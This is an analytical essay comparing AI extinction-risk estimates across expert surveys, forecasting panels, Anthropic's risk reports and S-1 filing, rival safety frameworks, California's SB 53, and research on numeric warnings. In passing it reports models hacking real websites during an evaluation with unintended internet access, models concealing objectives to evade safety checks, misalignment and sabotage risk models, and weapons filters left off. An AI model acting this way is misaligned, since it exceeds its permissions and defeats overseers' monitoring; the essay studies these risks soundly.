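Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected harsher criticisms. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, refused to take part and objected that some questions required respondents to assume machines would one day outperform people at everything. One question did include this assumption, and its median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5%. The three extinction questions did not include it and produced similar answers, so the assumption probably doesn't explain the result.

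Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained that respondents had to estimate the probability of extinction without knowing how it would happen or what the AI in question could do. Dietterich added that few of them were likely to have analysed the risk carefully, and nobody asked them to justify their predictions. Others suspected bias because AI Impacts, which ran the survey, had received money from effective altruist funders. Katja Grace, its lead researcher, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against extinction.

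### Who chooses to answer

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey. She told Scientific American that junior researchers and people keen to be heard were probably more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues had kept the invitation vague so that it wouldn't attract mainly worried people, and their checks found no large bias. But 85% of those they contacted didn't answer. About 45% of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment a chance of at least 10%. If only 20% of those who didn't answer would have given a chance that high, the share among all the AI authors contacted would be about 24%.

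Some groups are much more worried. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 among people attending a 2026 summit on existential security. A commenter on the survey pointed out that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become safety leaders. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted Grace's general question for an audience at Harvard, and the median answer before the event fell between 40% and 60%. The wording differed slightly, AI had advanced since 2023, and people who attend an event about extinction are unlikely to be typical.

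Selection affected the tournament too. Readers of the announcement noted that about 42% of its experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, and that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. Some of the gap between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% may therefore come from who took part and who stayed.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) investigated the reasons for such differences. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a large machine learning conference, and 111 (10%) responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale but did not give probabilities. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw future AI as a tool that people can switch off, and tended to think catastrophic risks were overstated. Others expected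 advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation, and worried more.

The least worried respondents also knew the least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that explaining these concepts would help, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about them, and his survey can't separate the two explanations. Most of the roughly ten safety researchers in the survey also came from the fellowship programme where he worked.

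Summaries of the survey can also mislead. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. A journalist who cited only one of these results could report that experts are alarmed or that many of them find the alarm excessive.

### What counts as a catastrophe

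The chart in Scribner's article that put catastrophic harm at 21.5% by 2030 comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The researchers could track responses for only some of their invitations, and 20% of those led to a completed survey. Other participants nominated themselves.

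The experts rated 24 risks, and each person rated only those within their expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. A harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if companies and governments took no further precautions. The 21.5% figure was for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design.

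Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described this as a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm "that could kill millions". But the experts could have been thinking of a very expensive cyberattack that killed nobody. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have focused on the kind of harm they could most easily picture, and that the thresholds aren't equivalent. Permanent authoritarian rule, for example, might be comparable to 100 million deaths rather than one million.

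A reader also can't add up the 18 risks, because one disaster could count under several headings and the experts never estimated the combined chance. If the risks were instead independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be about 85% likely.

The experts did estimate how much precautions would help. With "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts, the figure for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, and the figure for AI systems that pursue unintended goals fell from 17% to 9%. None of the 24 risks fell below 5%. This is some evidence against Amodei's claim that the right choices can make the risks "very small", although he presumably has stronger measures in mind and the experts' definition of catastrophe is much broader.

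A newer panel shows how the definition affects forecasts within a single group. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly since 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 58 superforecasters and 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people from industry and staff of policy think tanks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers May and June 2026, reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance.

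The institute also asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. If AI progresses slowly until 2030, the median expert put the chance of this at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If it progresses rapidly, so that AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the figures were 5% and 10%. The institute doesn't give a response rate in its summary of these results.

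Some surveys avoid numerical probabilities. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* describes a 2026 survey of national security professionals, in which 61% thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe was at or above the limit they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. Someone whose limit is 0.1% and someone whose limit is 20% could both be in that majority. Their answers show that the risk troubles them but can't support a figure of 25%.

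### When an average is better than its parts

With so many uncertain answers, it seems natural to average them. Suppose each person's estimate differs from the truth by a shared error, b, plus a personal error with a typical size of s. If the personal errors are independent, the expected squared error of the average of n people is

b<sup>2</sup> + s<sup>2</sup>/n

Suppose each person's estimate is typically off by 20 percentage points, independently of everyone else's. If there is no shared error, the average of 100 estimates will typically be wrong by only 2 points, because high and low guesses largely cancel out. If everyone also shares an error of 10 points, the average will typically be wrong by about 10.2 points, and asking 10,000 people reduces that only to about 10.

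In the tournament, taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation on the questions with known answers, so it removed some personal errors. But it couldn't help when superforecasters and experts erred in the same direction. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50, so any average of the two forecasts would have been at least $3 too low.

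Experts' forecasts about AI have repeatedly been wrong in the same direction. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters when language models would match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median respondent expected this after 2030. When the researchers ran the test, existing models already matched the team. Between Grace's surveys of 2022 and 2023, the date by which AI researchers expected machines to be able to do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Most respondents in 2022 had probably underestimated the pace of progress, so averaging their answers couldn't correct the error.

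These mistakes suggest that experts' estimates of risk could be too low, at least where they depend on how soon powerful AI arrives. Selection could make the same estimates too high. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and a bigger survey wouldn't show which. Grace's mean of 16.2% has a margin of error of only about 1.2 points, but that margin reflects how precisely the survey measured the opinions of people like those who replied, not how close those opinions are to the truth.

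Many of the estimates aren't independent. Delphi participants see one another's answers, the tournament's teams argued for months, and nearly everyone in the field has read the same few books and heard the same widely quoted figures. Yoshua Bengio and Dan Hendrycks, who have both publicly given a p(doom), are among the named participants in Grace's survey. Two people can't noticeably shift the median of more than a thousand answers, but anyone who cites their statements and the survey as separate support counts their views twice.

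### Amodei's range beside the others

Some survey and tournament results can be cited to support Amodei's 10% to 25%, and others to argue that he exaggerates. The table lists what the respondents were estimating. Results are medians unless marked otherwise.

| Group | Outcome | Deadline | Result | Can it be compared with 10% to 25%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | 5%; mean 16.2% | Only if Amodei meant an existential catastrophe |
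| AI experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% | No, unless he meant extinction by 2100 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% | No, for the same reason |
| AI experts, 2022 | More than a tenth of humanity killed within five years | 2100 | 12% | Roughly, if he meant mass death this century |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | More than a tenth of humanity killed within five years | 2100 | 2.13% | Roughly, on the same condition |
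| Panel experts, 2026 | More than a tenth of humanity killed within five years | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | Roughly, on the same condition |
| Delphi experts, 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 2030 | Mean 21.5% for dangerous capabilities | No; the outcome is far milder and the deadline much closer |

The closest match in the table, 21.5%, is one of the least valid comparisons. The AI authors' answers are more relevant, but whether they support Amodei depends on which average is used. Their mean of 16.2% falls within his range, but their median of 5% falls well below it. A minority of very high answers pulls up the mean. At least three quarters of them gave less than 25% on the general question. On the question about losing control of AI, 25% falls within the middle half of the answers. Musk's figure of up to 20% is also hard to compare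 with these answers because he, like Amodei, didn't define the outcome.

If Amodei's "civilizational collapse" means the death of about a tenth of humanity, the panel's 10% for rapid progress is probably the fairest comparison, since he expects rapid progress. Most of the panel does not. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of its forecasts fell far short of warnings from heads of AI companies about imminent superintelligence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put AGI at around 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Experts have tended to underestimate AI, which gives some reason to side with Amodei on speed. Even if he is right about speed, the panel's 10% supports only the bottom of his range.

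Hubinger's figure, more than 10% for extinction by about 2036, is easier to compare. The 2022 AI experts' median for extinction by 2050 was 1.1%. Their median for 2036 could be no higher, so his figure is at least nine times theirs. The 2022 forecasts are four years old, but even the 2026 panel, assuming rapid progress, gave only 5% by 2050 for a disaster that nine tenths of humanity might survive. The surveys show that many researchers take the risk of extinction seriously, but Hubinger's estimate is much higher than the typical expert's.

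Amodei could make his own range just as easy to compare by answering the panel's question: if progress is rapid, what is the probability that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2050 and by 2100?

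## How companies word risk in safety reports and securities filings

In safety reports and securities filings, Anthropic and its rivals mostly describe the dangers of AI as "low", "unlikely" or "high", and these words don't mean the same thing in every document. A legislator who wants a better-supported figure than Amodei's "25%" usually won't find one there. The companies have good reasons to be careful, because specialists examine these documents and investors or a state attorney general can cite them against the companies in court. Their staff also have more time to choose the wording than Amodei has in an interview.

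### What "unlikely" means to climate scientists

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defines probability words numerically. Its 2010 guidance for authors sets "likely" at a probability of 66% to 100%, "unlikely" at 0 to 33%, "very unlikely" at 0 to 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at 0 to 1%.

On this scale, Amodei's 25% is "unlikely", and so is a 10% chance, which is also the upper limit of "very unlikely". If Hubinger's own figure was no higher than a third, he could have used the panel's vocabulary to write that AI is unlikely to kill everyone within a decade, and few people would have noticed the post. The word describes only probability, not severity, so it applies equally to a 10% chance of rain and a 10% chance of extinction.

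The panel also asks authors to rate their confidence separately, from "very low" to "very high", according to how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. Authors generally state a likelihood only when their confidence is high. An author following this practice would probably report low confidence in any claim about extinction through superintelligence and give no probability.

### "Very low but not negligible"

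Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in February, the first under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling increasingly dangerous models. The report covers four threats. Anthropic rated both the risk of sabotage by its models and the risk that individuals or small groups use them to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It called the risk from automated research "very low". It rated the threat from new kinds of these weapons, which could do far more damage than Covid-19, as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

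That last rating comes closest to the climate panel's practice, because it separates the level of risk from how sure Anthropic is about it. But the summary of findings gives no numbers for any of these words, so a reader can't tell whether "very low" means one in a hundred or one in a million.

Anthropic did explain what would change its view of sabotage. It would consider serious sabotage "very unlikely" if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing their output. It would consider such sabotage "highly plausible" if models routinely did complex technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do, though the likelihood would also depend on the models' goals and on monitoring. These descriptions are more useful to a legislator than the ratings because an inspector could visit the company and check which one fits.

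A footnote to the same discussion gives a percentage, but only a relative one. Anthropic was mainly concerned with sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50% or more, and the footnote gives no starting level. Such sabotage would raise a 10% chance of catastrophe to 15%, or a 0.1% chance to 0.15%. So even a reader who knew exactly what "very low" meant would need a p(doom) to work out how much risk the sabotage would add.

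The sabotage rating draws on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, tests of how Claude Opus 4.6 behaved before release, and evidence that the model couldn't deceive its testers well enough to invalidate those tests. Such evidence can turn out to be wrong or incomplete, as Anthropic's did in one case. The safeguards it listed against known weapons included classifiers, which check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that these filters were off for 11 months, covering 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic disclosed this in August and downgraded its February verdict. A similar discovery couldn't undermine Amodei's 25% figure, because he never named a fact that it depends on.

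### Multiplying words

Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend, has risen. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In a later assessment, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for" its earlier models. By August 2026 the rating was "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents.

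The 186-page August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the argument about misalignment almost as an equation. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong, explains that Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm expected from misaligned models despite safeguards. Anthropic considers misalignment that is already known, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each kind, the risk is the probability that it exists, multiplied by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to stop. Anthropic then rates these quantities in words.

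| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it exists | Share that safeguards would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, in many situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, in particular situations | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with probability | Low |

A formula makes it easier to see where people disagree, as Carlsmith's premises did. But Carlsmith's premises had numbers, and nobody can multiply "very low" by "somewhat low". Anthropic calls the second kind of misalignment "very unlikely", which on the climate panel's scale could mean up to 10%. It says safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm. Even if that is as strong as the panel's "likely", safeguards could fail up to 34% of the time. Multiplying the two gives a 3.4% chance of unprevented harm. Anthropic presumably has a much lower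 figure in mind, but its wording is compatible with 3.4%, and it doesn't rate how bad that harm would be.

The words are also hard to combine when they describe evidence. Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four weaker claims. It says that its alignment tests and its experience with earlier models each make this kind of misalignment "unlikely". Experiments in which staff deliberately trained models to misbehave, and a review of how it trained the current ones, each make it "somewhat unlikely". Four such reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. For example, if the chance of misalignment started at 50% and each reason alone would lower it to 20%, all four together would lower it to about 0.4%.

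But the reasons aren't independent, because they depend heavily on another claim, that the models probably can't hide what they are doing. If there is a 5% chance that a misaligned model could hide from all four checks, the result is about 5% rather than 0.4%. These inputs are invented to illustrate how much the result depends on that claim. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic concedes many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

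Mowshowitz agrees that the models probably can't hide much yet, but he doubts that Anthropic would notice if they did something dangerous. In 141,006 runs of an evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet, and in three cases they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed its records after the incidents at OpenAI. The models made no particular effort to hide, so this is fairly direct evidence against the claim that safeguards would catch most of the harm.

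According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's individual claims pointed to a "very low" risk, but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. This is a sensible precaution, but it combines the level of risk with Anthropic's confidence in its estimate, which the climate panel reports separately. A reader who sees the rating go up can't tell whether the models became more dangerous, which might call for stronger safeguards, or Anthropic became less sure that they were safe, which might call for better tests.

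### "High" at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses "high" to describe what a model can do. A model counts as "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and as "Critical" if it could create unprecedented new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

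In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High capability in biology and chemistry. In the system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, the company wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It chose the rating as a precaution after tests that included questions about laboratory work.

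OpenAI used "High" to rate what a model could do without safeguards, while Anthropic used "low" to rate the danger that remains with them in place. The same model could deserve both ratings, so the labels alone don't show that OpenAI's models were more dangerous.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, is also based on what models can do. It defines "critical capability levels" at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards, and the company uses tests that should raise an alert before a model reaches one. In August 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had triggered the alert for knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it had not established that the model had reached the critical level. Neither company's framework gives a probability of catastrophe.

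| Document | Typical wording | What the wording rates | Main evidence | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate panel's guidance, 2010 | "Unlikely" | Probability of an outcome | Published research | 0 to 33% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | "Very low but not negligible" | Risk after safeguards | Tests of models and safeguards | None in the summary of findings |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | "Low", "somewhat unlikely" | Risk after safeguards, and each step of the argument | Tests, monitoring and experience with earlier models | None in the main claims |
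| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | "High" | What a model can do | Capability tests | A threshold for severe harm, but no probability |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | "Critical capability level" | What a model can do without safeguards | Capability tests with an early alert | No probability |

### Low this year, above 10% within a decade

Hubinger was one of two internal reviewers of the October 2025 report that called the risk "very low". Less than a year later, he put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. He could believe both because the report was about models in use in the summer of 2025, while his estimate was about systems nobody had built yet.

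The August report has a similarly narrow scope. It covers models that Anthropic had by 15 July 2026, including "Model 2", a more capable one that the company used only internally. Mowshowitz points out that the report covers future models only to the extent that current ones could corrupt them, for example by tampering with their training data. He would have liked Anthropic to project the risk from later models too.

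A low risk can add up over time. Suppose AI has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction in the next six months. If the chance stayed the same in every six-month period, the total over ten years would be about 2%. If it grew by 15% every six months, the total would be about 10%, even though the risk in the final six months would be only 1.4%. Someone who believed this could truthfully call the present risk low and still agree with Hubinger.

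The same calculation shows that the risk reports don't support Hubinger's figure. The result depends almost entirely on how fast the risk grows, which Anthropic doesn't estimate. The word "low" doesn't refute his figure either. Anthropic planned to publish a new report every three to six months, which suggests roughly how long it expects each rating to last.

### 1.97 is less than 2

How much the risk grows depends partly on how much AI speeds up its own development. This is the only subject on which outsiders have checked a company's wording against its private data. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, had already criticised the February report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's evidence didn't adequately support the "very low" rating for automated research. METR was sceptical of the survey Anthropic had relied on, because its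 own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before fully automating it.

In its public report in August, Anthropic conceded that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the threshold in its policy. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

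The public statement was literally true of 1.97, but it understated the acceleration. Someone who read "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily have assumed 1.3 or 1.5, and would not have known that Anthropic thought it might already have crossed the threshold. That omission matters more than the difference between 1.97 and 2, which is far too small to measure.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it finds it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR and Anthropic therefore disagree about how close the danger was, which someone who read only the word "low" would have missed.

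A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), measured the pace of progress more directly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports its finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself was probably responsible for most of the increase. Because METR measured part of what it claims about AI risk, it can state the quantity, the period and the margin of error, and another team with the same access could repeat the work.

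Other people can't repeat it without that access, though. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR admits that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public has to trust its judgement, as it has to trust Hubinger's. But METR at least describes the kind of evidence it saw and discloses that Anthropic removed some of it.

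The terms of a review also affect how independent it is. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's staff worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions, but a company with a veto can suppress a review it dislikes. For the November study, METR had much better access and the right to disclose if redactions had affected its findings.

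### "Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity"

In September 2026 the news site The State of AI pointed out that Anthropic's officers and directors would soon have to sign a description of the company's risks for investors. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) discussed how the lawyers might word the risk of civilization ending, and offered its own version.

Anthropic published its S-1 prospectus on 26 October. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risk factors in a filing of roughly 300. Most of these factors concern either risks any large technology company could face or Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. A single sentence drew the most attention, and ABC News quotes it in full in *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

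Anthropic writes there that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that "sufficiently advanced" systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers don't use appropriate safeguards. It doesn't state in its own voice that AI could destroy humanity. The same sentence describes the danger as greatest if the systems are misused, weaponized or replicated, or if they operate with a high degree of autonomy.

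Hubinger had written that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" The lawyers turned this belief into a concern that unnamed people have raised, and made it depend on a lack of safeguards, a condition that Hubinger did not attach to his 10% estimate.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and thinks it considerably plays down the danger. Journalists, however, made the company's sentence more definite. In ABC's subheading, Anthropic says that "its products" could pose an existential risk. This wording moves the danger from future systems to ones people can buy today and leaves out the safeguards. Nolan similarly refers to the technology the company sells.

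Neither the sentence nor the other passages that Nolan and ABC quote contain a probability. Nolan adds one herself by citing Amodei's 10% to 25%, which an investor could easily mistake for a figure from the prospectus.

Anthropic warns that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity to cover the harm. This describes the size of a possible loss, though it too is easy to misread as a claim about likelihood. A one-in-a-million accident could exceed the world's total insurance capacity, just as a likely one could. For investors, the warning means that the company might have to pay for the damage itself, which could make its shares worthless.

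Some of the less dramatic passages are better evidence. Anthropic reports that its most capable models have already shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. It says safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". It also warns that its ability to measure alignment may decline because models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. If that happens, a future rating of "low" will be less reliable than the present one.

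In the prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that its models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including safety research. Unless oversight keeps up, the company is moving toward the conditions in which it said in its February report that sabotage would be "highly plausible".

### Why lawyers list everything

American securities rules require a company to describe the important factors that make its shares risky, but not to estimate how probable each one is. If a prospectus contains a false statement about something important, or leaves out a fact that investors need to avoid being misled, people who bought the shares can sue under the Securities Act of 1933 without proving that the company intended to deceive them.

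A company loses very little by warning of a danger that never arrives, but it may face enormous claims if it omits one that does. Courts have also held that specific warnings can protect a company when investors complain that its optimistic forecasts misled them. Lawyers therefore have good reason to include remote risks, so the fact that Anthropic lists extinction among its risk factors is weak evidence that anyone considers it likely.

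A percentage would add legal risk without reducing any. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court ruled that investors can sue over an opinion in a prospectus if the company didn't sincerely hold it, or if the company left out facts about its basis that made the opinion misleading. If Anthropic put the chance of catastrophe at 25% in a prospectus, it might have to explain what that number was based on. A journalist can't sue Amodei for leaving out that explanation, and he has never given it in an interview.

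The law puts pressure on companies to admit what has already happened. Facebook warned investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data when Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had already done so. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed investors to pursue a claim that this warning was misleading because it presented the danger as hypothetical. This probably helps explain why Anthropic writes "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" instead of using only "may". Investors and legislators can learn more from the past-tense statements in a risk factor than from its statements about what could happen.

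### A threshold that Anthropic expected to cross

Anthropic made its most definite statement about risk in amendments to its prospectus. The first appeared at the start of November. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that it included new text on AI safety. That week Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its study, quoted the company as telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress.

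Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes two conditions for crossing the threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration must plausibly come from AI rather than from more computing power or other inputs. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

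On 10 November, five days after METR published its study, Anthropic amended the prospectus again and said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows either basis, so Anthropic could accept that the threshold applied without agreeing with METR about the present.

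METR can check an observed doubling against the company's records. An expected doubling is a forecast by people who know their own plans, and outsiders will have to wait to see whether it comes true. They should know within a few years at most, which makes the forecast much easier to judge than a p(doom).

Anthropic also writes the threshold itself and had revised the wording that summer. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change a threshold or find a way around it if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Anthropic instead declared that it had met the threshold, in a document where a false statement could be very expensive. That is some evidence that it takes the threshold seriously, though it doesn't show how dangerous the acceleration is.

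### What California forbids

Safety reports don't carry the same liability to investors as a prospectus, but a California law, SB 53, forbids developers of the most advanced models to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how the developers manage it. The law took effect in January 2026, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The ban doesn't apply to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances.

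SB 53's threshold for catastrophe is much lower than the one most people have in mind when they discuss p(doom). The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. In its February report, Anthropic used "catastrophic risk" to mean harms such as existential threats and the destabilization of global systems, and said it addresses the legal definition in separate documents. Anthropic could therefore call a risk "very low" in the report even if the risk under the law's definition were considerably higher.

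The law is best suited to statements about facts. An investigator can establish from a company's records whether its weapons filters were running. If the company said they were on when they weren't, the attorney general could ask whether the error was material, and the company could answer that it hadn't known the filters were off and had good reason to believe what it wrote. "Not yet by a factor of 2" would be a harder case, because the statement was literally true and the dispute is over what it left out.

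A p(doom) would be even harder to prove false. Hubinger gave his as a personal view, so it may not count as a statement by Anthropic. Amodei more clearly speaks for the company, but to show that his 25% was false, the attorney general would need to know the true probability. The state might have a case if his private estimate were 2% or 60%, because he would not have been speaking in good faith.

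## Whether numbers make a warning more convincing

A percentage can mislead people who take it for a measurement, even if no court could prove it false. Shendruk and Gold both think this happens when someone with Hubinger's title says "10%". Psychologists have tested parts of this claim about listeners, though mostly on topics other than AI.

Adding a number to a warning might draw more attention to it, make the danger seem greater, or make people trust the speaker more. Each of these effects can happen without the others, though critics often treat them as one. Someone might click on a headline about a 10% chance of extinction and decide that the researcher is a crank. Someone else, who had feared the chance was 50%, might trust the researcher and feel relieved. A speaker borrows authority by using a number only if it makes people trust the speaker or the warning more.

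### Exact figures and confident speakers

On this point, psychologists usually cite a 2014 experiment by Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* describes its two parts. In the first, participants saw other people's answers to factual questions, some exact ("2,611 miles") and some round ("2,600 miles"), and judged the people who gave exact answers to be more confident. In the second, 163 people played a paid game of guessing prices, with suggestions such as $60 or $63 from an audience. When they then chose audience members to advise them in later rounds, they preferred those who had been more exact. Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* points out that the players were responding to apparent confidence, which a charlatan can imitate with false precision.

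Everyone in that experiment gave a number, so it compares exact numbers with round ones and doesn't show whether adding a number to a verbal warning makes it more convincing. The figures from Amodei and Hubinger are round. *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* explains that people usually take round numbers as approximate unless the speaker adds a word like "exactly". Hubinger's "10%" is therefore more like $60 than $63, whereas the 17.42% p(doom) in the forum post is more like $63.

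Extra digits can also backfire. *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* found that people believed a risk estimate less when it had more decimal places, and also thought the risk was lower. This may not contradict the pricing game. A shop charges an exact price, so $63 suggests that someone has seen the label, but it is hard to imagine how anyone could know a personal risk to several decimal places. Similarly, *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* says that listeners may take precision as a sign of expertise unless they think the speaker has no basis for it. Two experiments in *Context, precision, and social perception* showed that the setting changes what people infer about a speaker who says "forty-nine minutes" instead of "fifty". *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions* notes that people tend to follow precise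 advisers but find round numbers easier to take in, which may make them like round numbers more.

*Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review of research on probability words and numbers, gives the closest support for Shendruk. Vague words can suggest that a speaker doesn't know much, while numbers suggest that someone has measured or calculated something. But the review also describes a principle, proposed by the psychologists David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten, that a forecast should be only as precise as the event allows. On their view, a speaker who gives a single figure for something nobody can calculate will seem less credible. A range such as 60% to 80% may avoid the problem.

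So the same research predicts that "10%" will make Hubinger more convincing to listeners who assume somebody can calculate the chance of extinction, and less convincing to those who realise that nobody can. The size of each group is unknown.

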